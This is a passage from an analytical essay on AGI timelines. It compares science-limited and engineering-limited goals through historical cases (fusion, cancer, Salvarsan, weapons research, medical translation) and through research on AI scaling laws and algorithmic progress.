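where n is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, T is the temperature and τ is the confinement time, a measure of how long the fuel holds its heat. At a typical density of 10<sup>20</sup> and a temperature of 10 keV, or about 116 million °C, the fuel must hold its heat for about three seconds.

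Nobody could calculate the confinement time in a real machine. At these temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Magnetic fields can keep it away from the walls, but turbulence carried heat out far faster than early theory predicted. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted controlled fusion "within the next two decades". British scientists announced in January 1958 that their ZETA machine had probably achieved it, and withdrew the claim a few months later.

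Designers didn't have a full theory, so they measured confinement in many machines and fitted a formula that relates it to size, magnetic field, current and heating power. The formula is an empirical regularity, like an AI scaling law, and the designers of ITER, a giant experimental reactor in France, relied on it when they chose the reactor's size. Researchers were surprised to find that stronger heating made the plasma leak heat faster. Then in 1982 a German team discovered a state that nobody had predicted, now called H-mode, in which the plasma held its heat about twice as well. ITER's design depends on H-mode.

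By August 2026 only one machine, the National Ignition Facility in California, had produced more fusion energy than went into its fuel, according to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026). The facility uses lasers instead of magnets. In December 2022 its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules. The lasers consumed about 422 megajoules of electricity, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise*, so the fusion output was less than 1 per cent of that amount.

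ITER should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of plasma heating for at least 400 seconds. It has no equipment to generate electricity, and World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) estimates that it may need another 300 megawatts of electricity to run. A steam turbine turns about a third of the heat it receives into electricity, so ITER would use more electricity than it made even if it had one. Construction began in 2010 with first plasma due in 2018. In 2016 the project moved that date to 2025, and its 2024 plan puts the first deuterium fusion in 2035.

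Private companies hope to be quicker. The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a smaller magnetic machine, SPARC, designed to release more than ten times the energy that heats its plasma. Its chief executive said in August that the machine was "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*), and the company expected to start it within months. Shankland, who works for the company, writes that expert reviewers doubted only whether it could build the magnets. Those magnets use a class of superconductors that physicists discovered in 1986. That discovery, from outside fusion research, made smaller machines possible, although no one in the 1950s had listed it as missing.

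A machine that meets its energy target would still not be a power plant. Tritium is very rare in nature, and TechSpot reports that laboratories have bred it only on a small scale. It also reports that no material has yet been shown to withstand years inside a reactor. ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, expects experiments in the next decade to produce substantial power only in bursts, perhaps no more than 20 seconds long.

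Target dates for fusion power vary accordingly. The start-up Helion plans to supply Microsoft with electricity in 2028. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, expects a pilot plant by the late 2030s but a commercial reactor only around mid-century. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 26 planned plants with target dates from the early 2030s to the 2050s, according to Petronotícias' *Agência Internacional de Energia Atômica vê avanços na fusão nuclear*. Under its new strategy, the European Union aims to have two pilot facilities running by the early 2030s, and rules and support for the first commercial plants in place by 2034 (World Nuclear News, *EU launches fusion energy strategy*, 2026). China aims for commercial use by 2050.

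Some supporters blame the delay on money. In 1976 American officials drew up plans for several levels of spending. The most ambitious would have led to a demonstration plant by about 1990, and the cheapest might never have led to one. Later budgets fell below even the cheapest plan. Private investment has since grown a lot, and fusion companies raised a record $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). More money in the 1970s would probably have helped. But the 1976 planners did not know what strong heating would do to confinement, or that H-mode existed, so their 1990 date was much less reliable than a construction schedule.

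Fusion is the main case against treating known principles as a sign of speed. In the 1950s, people knew the principles of the reaction but not how the plasma would behave, and nobody could calculate roughly what a design would do. By a strict definition, then, fusion was not engineering-limited at the time. But Bhabha and many others thought they knew enough, so anyone applying the distinction then could have put fusion in the wrong class. Reclassifying it now would keep the rule true but make it less useful for forecasting. Missing science is also a weaker explanation for the delay today, since designers have good formulas for confinement and a commercial plant still looks at least several years away.

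### Cancer

The campaign against cancer included a large gamble on viruses as a cause. In 1911 Peyton Rous, a pathologist in New York, had shown that something smaller than a bacterium could transmit a tumour from one chicken to another. By the 1960s researchers knew of viruses that caused cancer in several kinds of animal. If viruses also caused common human cancers, researchers might be able to find them and make vaccines, as they had for polio.

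The US National Cancer Institute began a programme to do this for leukaemia in 1964, and widened it a few years later into the Special Virus Cancer Program. Its managers borrowed planning methods from missile and space projects. They charted the steps from finding a virus to making a vaccine, with decision points along the way, and contracted laboratories to carry out each step. After 1971 the programme grew with the rest of the cancer budget. It spent hundreds of millions of dollars without finding a virus behind most human cancers. In 1974 an outside committee under the geneticist Norton Zinder concluded that the institute had started such a narrowly directed programme before scientists knew enough to justify it.

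In 1976 Dominique Stehelin, Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and Peter Vogt made a DNA copy of the gene that lets Rous's virus cause cancer, and used it to search for similar genes elsewhere. They found one in the DNA of healthy chickens and other birds. The virus had picked up the gene from a chicken cell, so a cell's own genes could cause cancer if something altered them. In 1982 several teams found that a change in a single letter of DNA had turned a normal human gene into a bladder cancer gene. The programme's charts had no box for this result, but the animal virus research it supported helped make it possible.

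For some cancers, the new knowledge turned a science-limited goal into an engineering-limited one. In 1960 researchers in Philadelphia noticed an abnormally small chromosome in patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia. Others later found that two chromosomes had exchanged pieces, joining two genes, and by 1990 they had shown that the joined gene could cause leukaemia in mice. Chemists then had a definite target, the overactive protein that the gene produces. American regulators approved imatinib, which blocks this protein, in 2001. In the main trial, about nine in ten patients were alive after five years. Approval came about eleven years after the mouse results, which is close to the pace of an engineering project, but 41 years after the discovery of the chromosome.

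Viruses did turn out to cause some human cancers. In the early 1980s Harald zur Hausen's group in Germany found two types of human papillomavirus in cervical cancers, and a vaccine followed in 2006. This was the kind of success the American programme had aimed for, though the virus and the cancer were different.

Doctors made other gains without understanding the causes. They tested combinations of drugs for childhood leukaemia in trials and kept the ones that worked better. About 90 per cent of children with the most common form now survive for at least five years, compared with fewer than 10 per cent in the early 1960s. In the 1970s, cisplatin made testicular cancer curable in most patients. A physicist had discovered the drug's effect on cells by accident while passing an electric current through bacteria.

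None of these successes was a general cure for cancer. The closest thing to an overall measure of progress is the age-adjusted death rate. In the United States it was about 199 per 100,000 people a year in 1971, when Nixon signed the National Cancer Act. It rose to about 215 in 1991 and fell to about 142 by 2023, which is 34 per cent below the peak and nearly 30 per cent below the 1971 level. Much of the fall came from less smoking and earlier detection, which owe little to the discovery of cancer genes. After 55 years, doctors can cure many particular cancers, but they still don't have the general cure promised for 1976.

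### Salvarsan

Europeans first recorded an outbreak of syphilis in 1494–95, and for four centuries doctors treated it mainly with mercury, which poisoned patients and seldom cured them. In 1905 Fritz Schaudinn and Erich Hoffmann found the microbe that causes the disease, and five years later doctors had an effective drug for it.

The syphilis drug Salvarsan came from Paul Ehrlich's laboratory in Frankfurt. Ehrlich had noticed that dyes stain some cells but not others, and he reasoned that a chemical might similarly attach to a microbe and poison it without harming the patient. He could not predict which chemical would do this. His team started from atoxyl, an arsenic compound that killed the parasites that cause sleeping sickness but could also blind patients, and made hundreds of variations on it. Alfred Bertheim made compound 606 in 1907, and an assistant set it aside as ineffective. Sahachiro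 Hata, who had learned in Tokyo how to infect rabbits with syphilis, retested the collection in 1909 and found that 606 cured them. Ehrlich announced the result in April 1910, and the drug went on sale later that year.

Nobody knew how Salvarsan worked. Ehrlich was wrong even about its structure, which chemists established only in 2005. Researchers tried arsenic compounds on syphilis partly because Schaudinn mistakenly thought the newly discovered bacterium that causes it was related to the parasites of sleeping sickness, which are protozoa.

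The team did need some knowledge first. Without knowing which microbe caused the disease, it could not have told whether a compound was killing that microbe, and without infected rabbits it would have had to try hundreds of arsenic compounds on people. Ehrlich had an existing drug to improve, a quick test and a definite target. But he had no governing principle from which to calculate, before making a compound, whether it would work.

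The same approach was much slower elsewhere. Chemists in Germany and other countries went on screening dyes and metal compounds against common bacterial infections, but found no drug that worked well until Gerhard Domagk tested Prontosil in 1932. From 1955 the National Cancer Institute screened chemicals and plant extracts against tumours on a far larger scale. One success was paclitaxel, from the bark of the Pacific yew. Botanists collected the bark in 1962, and regulators approved the drug thirty years later. Screening can be very fast when a good compound happens to be close to the starting point, but nobody can tell beforehand whether one is.

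Salvarsan was also an imperfect solution because it was unstable in air, had serious side effects, and required repeated injections. A more soluble version appeared in 1912, and penicillin replaced both in the 1940s. If penicillin counts as the solution instead, the wait from the discovery of the microbe was 38 years.

### Known or unknown, quick or slow

The table places each goal by its most commonly used clock start and counts anything within ten years as quick.

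| | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Principles known | Atomic bomb: 6½ years from fission. Moon landing: 8 years from Kennedy's commitment | Fusion power: unfinished 92 years after the first laboratory fusion |
| Principles not known | Salvarsan: 5 years from the discovery of the microbe | General cure for cancer: unfinished 55 years after the National Cancer Act |

Every box has at least one entry, so knowing the principles neither guarantees speed nor is necessary for it. Several entries would change boxes if we chose a different starting date. The moon landing becomes slow if we count from 1903. The bomb becomes a slow goal whose principles were not yet known if we count from Szilard's idea in 1933. Comparing AGI with these cases also requires choosing a starting date, which could be the 1950s, the first large neural networks of the 2010s, or the spending of the past few years.

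The table can't be used to estimate how often goals fall into each box. Its cases are famous partly because they were surprisingly quick or disappointingly slow. Someone could have supported either conclusion by picking three more cases like the bomb, to show that knowledge brings speed, or three more like fusion, to show that it doesn't.

Five cases also can't separate the effect of knowledge from other causes. The bomb and the moon landing had known principles, but they also had enormous budgets, a rival to beat and a clear end point. Fusion had much less money for most of its history, and a higher standard to meet. The bomb had to explode and the moon rocket had to fly a few times, at almost any price, whereas a fusion plant must run for years and sell electricity that customers can afford. Physicists achieved fusion by the bomb's looser standard in 1952. Similarly, the first AI that matches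 people at virtually any cognitive task could come well before one that does so cheaply and reliably enough to take over their work.

Finally, two of the five goals are unfinished and could take much longer than the table shows. Leaving such goals out would make past technological progress look faster than it was. A fair estimate needs a long list of goals chosen before checking which ones succeeded.

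## What counts of inventions and projects show

For estimating how long goals take once people know enough to reach them, larger samples are a better guide than five famous cases. Researchers have counted inventions, medical treatments, nuclear weapons programmes and construction projects. But they measured time from different starting points, and most counted only successes.

### How long inventions waited

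For *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?* (2026), the technology writer Brian Potter used Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate how much earlier people could have built each of 190 major inventions, on a list that runs to about 1970. The estimates assumed a skilled team that could run engineering trials but could not develop new scientific frameworks.

For 166 of the inventions, the model estimated the earliest date at which the team could plausibly have succeeded and a later date from which the job would have been straightforward. In the results, reprinted by the blog (Roughly) Daily, 107 inventions (64 per cent) appeared within 50 years of the plausible date, and 150 (90 per cent) within 50 years of the straightforward date. More than half appeared within ten years of the straightforward date. But 30 came more than a century after the plausible date, and eight came more than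 a thousand years after it.

Medical inventions had the longest waits and electronic ones the shortest. Potter suggests people were reluctant to tinker with medicine because mistakes were so dangerous. The Japanese surgeon Hanaoka Seishu crippled his mother and blinded his wife while working out the dose for a general anaesthetic. Other inventions came late because they had little use earlier. Hypodermic needles were not much use until there was something worth injecting, such as morphine, which chemists first isolated in the early nineteenth century. Few people needed Elisha Otis's safety brake before lifts became common. Some long waits are misleading because the version on the list barely worked. John Loud patented a ballpoint pen in 1888, but László Bíró usually gets the credit for a useful one, in 1938. In a few cases, such as the safety pin, it seems nobody had the idea earlier.

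The waits became shorter over time. All 60 inventions made after 1900 came within 50 years of their straightforward date, and three-quarters came within ten. Potter concludes that inventors have become quicker to notice opportunities. That may be true, but part of the decline is due to the method. The wait for an invention that depends on quantum mechanics can't be longer than quantum mechanics has existed, and later inventions more often depend on recent knowledge.

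Potter also looked at what had delayed each invention, and found that the obstacle was missing technology far more often than missing science. The transistor needed the quantum theory of how electrons behave in solids, and radio needed Heinrich Hertz's demonstration of electromagnetic waves. But the jet engine needed better compressors and steels that could withstand the heat, and the aeroplane needed a light enough engine.

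This result identifies only the last obstacle removed before each invention, so it gives less support than it seems to for the view that AGI is an engineering problem. An invention may be science-limited for centuries, become engineering-limited after a discovery, and then be delayed another decade by the lack of a better steel. Potter's method would class that invention as limited by technology. He also says that anyone who removed enough technological obstacles would eventually reach a scientific one.

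He also starts counting late, only once the tools and materials exist as well as the principles. Under his method, the long period in which Charles Babbage's computer had to wait for more precise metalworking would not count as delay. His figures also don't measure how long anyone spent trying, since for much of the time nobody may have wanted the invention.

Potter calls the dates an AI's best guess and doesn't vouch for their accuracy. The AI estimated them in hindsight, which could make the necessary steps look more obvious than they were. The list also leaves out anything people haven't built, such as fusion power, so we can't use it to estimate how often goals with known principles fail.

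If AGI's prerequisites already exist, Potter's figures for the twentieth century suggest that AGI could follow within a decade or so. But his method works only if someone can list the prerequisites. People can do that for a jet engine because they have built one, whereas the two sides disagree about what AGI's prerequisites are.

### How much new science weapons needed

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense set up Project Hindsight to find out what it had gained from the about $10 billion it had spent on research between 1945 and 1963. The project studied 20 weapons and other military equipment, including nuclear missiles, torpedoes, a cargo aircraft and a howitzer. Where possible, teams of scientists and engineers compared each one with an older system that did a similar job. They looked for parts that used new knowledge, then interviewed people until they had traced each new idea to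 its source. They called an idea, together with the first work that showed it was feasible, an "event".

*Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, covers 710 events. The project's director, Colonel Raymond Isenson, classed 91 per cent of them as technology and 9 per cent as science. Fewer than 16 per cent of the technology events depended on science done since 1935. The rest relied on trial and measurement or nineteenth-century theory, or were inventions that needed no scientific explanation.

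Hardly any system owed much of its improvement to a single idea. A lighter howitzer with about 40 per cent more range took five to seven events, while turning the Minuteman I missile into the Minuteman II took about fifty. *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson's 1967 summary in *Science*, reported that only 10 per cent of the innovations existed when engineers designed the older systems, which had been in use 10 to 20 years earlier. Enough new ideas therefore arrived during the period to produce large improvements.

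This is good evidence for Aschenbrenner's claim that many small and individually unpredictable ideas can add up to steady progress. But the evidence comes from projects that improved an existing kind of weapon. Isenson thought the first fission bomb would probably not have fitted the pattern, because a few important advances by physicists seemed to account for it. Whether Hindsight is a good precedent for AGI depends on whether AGI would be a better version of today's models or something as new as the bomb.

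Isenson also found that development of at least three systems, the Bullpup missile, the C-141 cargo aircraft and the Lance missile, began after assurances that the necessary scientific and technical knowledge was in hand. The dates of the events showed that these assurances were wrong. For Lance, about 41 per cent of the events came after development had started. Isenson explained that designers judge a proposed system by extrapolating from experience, and that they have to extrapolate further for more advanced systems.

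All three systems eventually entered service despite these mistakes. Since nearly all of Hindsight's events were technological, most of what the designers lacked was probably technology too. Similarly, a laboratory that says it knows how to build AGI could be wrong and still not need any new science. It might just have a lot more engineering to do than it expected.

### Why a rival study found the opposite

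The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. The report, known as TRACES, appeared in 1968 and covered the history of five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video recorder, the electron microscope, the magnetic materials called ferrites, and matrix isolation, a way of trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas so that chemists can study them. It classed about 70 per cent of the events in these histories as "non-mission research", meaning work done to gain knowledge and not to solve a practical problem.

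The two studies reached different conclusions mainly because one covered a longer period. Hindsight's teams generally went back only to about 1945, though they accepted some scientific work from as early as 1935. The TRACES researchers went back as far as the 1850s. They traced the history of ferrites, which early computers used for memory, from research on crystals in 1895, through work on ceramics, telecommunications and the theory of magnetism, to the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s.

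Non-mission research was most common 20 to 30 years before an innovation. For a missile designed in 1960, that was between 1930 and 1940, so Hindsight's cut-off would have excluded much of it. Isenson's own figures are consistent with this. Basic research aimed at a particular problem was used in a weapon after about nine years, but some research with no such aim took 20 years or more.

The studies also differed in what they traced and how they classified the work behind it. Most of Hindsight's systems had predecessors, while TRACES included some quite new kinds of product, which probably depended more on recent science. Hindsight's teams classified work mainly by what people did, so they counted developing a new material as technology. TRACES classified it by why people did it, so the same work could count as non-mission research if nobody had a use for the material in mind. Each agency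 got a result that favoured the kind of research it mainly funded.

Covering a longer span does not automatically make a study more accurate. If researchers go back far enough, they can trace every missile to Newton's laws, and science will seem essential to everything, whereas over only five years it will seem to contribute almost nothing. To find out whether a goal was science-limited, they would have to look at what people still had to discover after they started work on it. Neither study sorted its events that way, although Hindsight came close when it dated events relative to the start of a weapon's development.

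Both percentages also depend on counting each event equally. In Hindsight's total, a discovery that led to the transistor counts no more than a better way to weld aluminium. Isenson defended this by pointing out that a transistor would be of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the other components were still large and unreliable. This shows that the smaller advances were necessary, but not that they were equally hard to replace. Engineers who lacked one kind of steel could often use another, whereas nothing else available could have done the transistor's job in such a small space. A project can therefore count as 91 per cent technology and still be unable to start until someone makes one discovery.

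### Medicine

The best-known study of this kind in medicine is by the American medical researchers Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, and appeared in *Science* in 1976. They asked specialists to choose the ten most important recent advances in treating diseases of the heart and lungs, such as open-heart surgery. They then identified 529 scientific articles essential to these advances and classed 62 per cent of them as basic research, meaning work on how the body, a disease or a treatment functions. In 41 per cent of all the articles, the scientists who did the work had shown no interest in a clinical use.

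These figures overlap. Even if every article in the 41 per cent was basic research, another 21 per cent of the total must have been basic research by people who had a medical purpose. Researchers can therefore search for a new principle while working towards a practical goal.

Governments and funding bodies often relied on Comroe and Dripps's argument when they increased spending on basic research. *From bedside to bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2010) tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies and concluded that the original method was not repeatable, reliable or valid. Its new method started from five important advances chosen by a panel of experts and used databases of scientific papers to trace the research behind them. By this method, only between 2 and 21 per cent of the research was basic. Some of the difference from Comroe and Dripps's 62 per cent may come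 from the change of subject, and Grant and colleagues warned readers not to make too much of their own figures. Still, with estimates ranging from 2 to 62 per cent, a general claim that breakthroughs depend on basic science is weak evidence about AGI.

In a 2008 paper in *Science*, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis, John Ioannidis and two colleagues measured time instead. They looked at treatments reported to be effective in at least one very influential study, meaning one that other papers had cited 1,000 times or more. There were 32 such treatments, according to *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008). For each, they measured from the first paper or patent describing the substance or technique to the first such study.

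The median treatment took 24 years, and the middle half took between 14 and 44 years, according to the passages quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*. The median was 27 years when counted from the first member of the same class of treatments. Treatments whose benefits held up in later studies had taken about 17 years, compared with 44 for those whose benefits later proved smaller or non-existent. For example, researchers had known about vitamin E and oestrogens for decades before studies in the 1990s credited them with implausibly large effects on survival.

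This lag doesn't measure how long doctors spent trying to reach a goal. The AIDS drug AZT had a lag of 23 years, close to the study's median, but for most of that time nobody had described AIDS.

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, includes failures, which most of these counts leave out. It followed 101 findings published in leading basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983, all described in the original papers as very promising for medicine. By 2003 only five had led to a licensed treatment, and only one of those was used extensively. The study also found that a finding with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later, and that clinical testing came about eight times as fast when the original paper had an author who worked in industry.

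Industry's involvement may have sped up the work, or companies may have picked the findings that were easiest to develop. A success rate of about 5 per cent in two decades is far lower than a list of famous treatments would suggest. Many of the scientists who reported these findings had probably learned something useful about a disease, but they rarely knew enough to calculate what a drug would do in a patient. Even if such a finding removes one scientific obstacle, it does not usually make a cure engineering-limited.

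People often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach patients. The figure appears in both Grant and colleagues' study and the 2008 study of influential treatments, but they measured different things. *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that few were comparable, because they used different start and end points. It concluded that what was known about the delays was of limited use to people managing research. That knowledge is even less useful for estimating how long a discovery in AI would take to become a working system, since software doesn't need clinical trials.

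### Goals whose principles people certainly knew

After August 1945 it was clear that an atomic bomb was possible, and the American government published a general account of how it had made one. Every later national programme therefore pursued an engineering-limited goal.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere counted 34 countries that had tried to obtain nuclear weapons, including the United States. Nine succeeded, and they took 14 years on average. The standard deviation was 13 years, so the average is a poor guide to how long any one country took. Sempere classed the other 25 as failures, though he was uncertain about the history of six of them. The failed programmes lasted 20 years on average, excluding those six.

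Many of these countries stopped because they decided that a bomb was not in their interest, which helps explain why only about one in four succeeded at a goal with known principles. Some were never very determined. The Swiss government set up a secret commission on nuclear weapons in 1957, received a favourable recommendation, and kept studying the question through a series of committees until 1988. Germany, Japan and South Korea have the industry and skills to build a bomb but have chosen not to. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them, but Sempere's count probably treats it as a failure, since the nine successes seem to be today's nuclear powers.

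The figures are therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to build a bomb. They are better evidence that, even when people know how to do something, whether they do it depends heavily on politics, money and access to materials. Some of these factors also apply to AGI. For example, a government could restrict the supply of chips, or a company could decide that a powerful system was too dangerous to finish. A forecast based only on technical difficulty would leave out both possibilities.

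Large construction projects often run far behind schedule, even when politicians have approved the work and engineers have built similar things before. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies project management at the University of Oxford, has collected data on more than 16,000 large projects in over 20 fields, from bridges to computer systems. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and the journalist Dan Gardner report that only 8.5 per cent of them finished both on budget and on time, and only 0.5 per cent met both targets and delivered the benefits their planners had promised.

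Such projects are often late, but usually not by a large multiple. In a 2014 study of 245 large dams, Flyvbjerg and three colleagues found that construction took on average 44 per cent longer than planned, and that about eight in ten dams were late. An overrun of that size would stretch a five-year schedule to about seven years, though ITER has slipped much further.

Cost overruns average about 120 per cent for nuclear power stations but only 1 per cent for solar farms, even though engineers understand the principles of both. Flyvbjerg and Gardner argue that solar farm builders improve with practice because they install many identical panels, whereas each nuclear station is a huge and partly unique job. A data centre full of identical chips is more like a solar farm in this respect, but training a new kind of model at an untried scale is less so.

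Flyvbjerg argues that promoters often understate costs and delays to get a project approved, so some of the overrun in these figures reflects deliberate underestimates rather than unexpected problems. A dam's schedule is also based on a detailed design. Nobody has a comparable design for AGI, so it would be very optimistic to allow for only a 44 per cent overrun in a laboratory's forecast.

None of these datasets directly compares how long engineering-limited and science-limited goals take, and no published dataset appears to. Potter sorted inventions by whether science or technology had been the obstacle, but counted only the time after the obstacle was gone. Sempere and Flyvbjerg timed goals with known principles but had no science-limited goals for comparison. The medical studies measured how long discoveries took to reach patients, not how long people had waited for the discoveries.

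To make the comparison, someone would have to classify a large set of goals from old research plans or forecasts, using only what people knew at the time. They would then have to follow every goal, including those that people abandoned or are still pursuing. Without such data, forecasters have to choose their own historical comparisons, as the researcher Tom Davidson did in a 2021 forecast of AGI. Classifying the goals would also be difficult. The people who gave assurances about Bullpup, Lance and the C-141 would have called all three engineering-limited, without knowing how much they still had to learn.

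## Whether AI's gains have come from scale or from new ideas

Researchers have tried to separate the AI gains that came from scale, meaning more computing power, larger models and more data, from those that came from better methods, much as Project Hindsight sorted advances in weapons. If scale produced most of the gains, companies may be able to reach AGI by spending more, which supports the engineering view. If a few rare ideas produced them, companies may have to wait for another, which supports the science view. A steady supply of small improvements would also support the engineering view, because companies can plan around it.

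### What a scaling law predicts

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities for every word in a text. A word given a 50 per cent chance contributes 0.69, and one given a 25 per cent chance contributes 1.39, so a lower loss means better prediction.

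In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the losses of many models to the formula

L = E + A / N<sup>a</sup> + B / D<sup>b</sup>.

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens of text it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. A and B set how much a limited model and limited data add to the loss, and the exponents a and b set how fast those amounts shrink as N and D grow. Researchers estimate all five constants from smaller training runs, then use the formula to predict the loss of a larger one.

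Suppose, with round numbers chosen only for illustration, that E is 1.7, A is 400, B is 900 and both exponents are 1/3. A model with 1 billion weights, trained on 27 billion tokens, then has a loss of

1.7 + 400/1,000 + 900/3,000 = 2.4.

That corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of about 9 per cent. If the builders make both the model and the data eight times as large, each penalty halves, the loss falls to 2.05, and the typical probability rises to about 13 per cent. The computing power for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so this takes 64 times as much. Another 64-fold increase lowers the loss only to about 1.88. How the builders divide the computing power between model size and data also matters. If they had used the first 64-fold increase entirely for a larger model, the loss would have been 2.1 instead of 2.05.

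The formula does not predict what a model with a loss of 2.05 can do. Abilities are hard to infer from loss partly because a small improvement in prediction can have a large effect on a long task. Suppose a task has ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes about 11 per cent of such tasks. At 95 per cent, it completes about 60 per cent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review published in April 2026, cites research suggesting that many abilities that seem to appear suddenly improve smoothly when measured more finely. This helps forecasters with tasks they already measure, but not with abilities that nobody has tested.

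When OpenAI published loss figures in November 2026, Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the figures, he also proposed that laboratories agree not to push loss below certain limits until they can monitor AI better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that most other methods in AI are ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data.

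Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led an influential 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows.

Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had losses between about 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concluded that a model's loss roughly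 indicates its minimum capability, but not its maximum.

His other two objections are to using loss as a limit, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). A company could make its loss figure worse without weakening the model, and a limit on pre-training alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's comparison is good evidence that the gain from GPT-4o to o3 did not come from better text prediction. It is weaker evidence that the gain came from new ideas, because reinforcement learning also uses computing power, and companies were spending more on it.

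Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found a similar pattern in reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, scores on the capabilities index rose over time about 52 per cent as fast as the best score in the group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. So about half the progress probably came from something other than better pre-training. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

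Pre-training is still improving, however. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text.

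Forum commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the acceleration to OpenAI fixing a problem that had hampered its efforts to scale up pre-training for two years. In this account, OpenAI then applied two years of ordinary research at once and used computing power it already had. The account is plausible, though it relies partly on guesses about which models share the same pre-training. If it is right, scale and better methods both contributed. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against the computing power OpenAI used, which would help separate the two.

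### Dividing the credit

Researchers compare scale with methods by estimating how much computing power a better method saves. The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 analysed published results for hundreds of language models. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), Ho's team estimated that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, with efficiency doubling every eight months. The computing power used for training grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. In factors of ten, methods contributed a little over four and computing power seven.

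Ho's team could use only published models. Developers tended to use newer methods in larger training runs, so the effects of method and scale are hard to separate. One later critic argued that correcting for this could reduce the team's estimate by about a factor of ten.

To find out which ideas were responsible, Gundlach's team, based mainly at MIT, trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computing power each version needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the computing power needed by less than half. Together they made a modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even after adding rough published estimates for changes they had not tested, the researchers could explain a gain of less than a hundredfold.

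They found much of the missing gain when they compared models of different sizes. To reach one level of loss, an LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as a transformer. To reach a lower one, it needed 29 times as much. The researchers extended these trends to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, their figure for a notable model's training budget in 2023, and estimated these gains:

| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency |
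|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better division of the budget between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| All the other improvements they included | 2.6-fold |
| Total, multiplied together | about 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total, and the transformer alone accounts for 72 per cent. The second change is the one in the worked example above. Kaplan and colleagues published rules in 2020 that put too much of the budget into model size, and Hoffmann's team corrected them in 2022.

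The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation from very small models, the largest of which had 29 million weights, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. A slightly different trend for LSTMs would change the figure a good deal, and other researchers have done little work on how to scale LSTMs well. The experiments also left out improvements in training data and everything after 2023, including reasoning models. The total still falls short of Ho's estimate by a factor of 6.5.

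If the extrapolation is roughly right, one idea, the transformer, accounts for most of the gain in efficiency, which supports the science view. But the transformer improved efficiency much less at small scale. For a model trained with only 10<sup>16</sup> operations, all the improvements together may have increased efficiency just 20-fold. The progress then can't be divided into separate shares for the transformer and for computing power, because the effect of each depends on the other. The result also supports Hassabis's view that laboratories need large computers to test new ideas.

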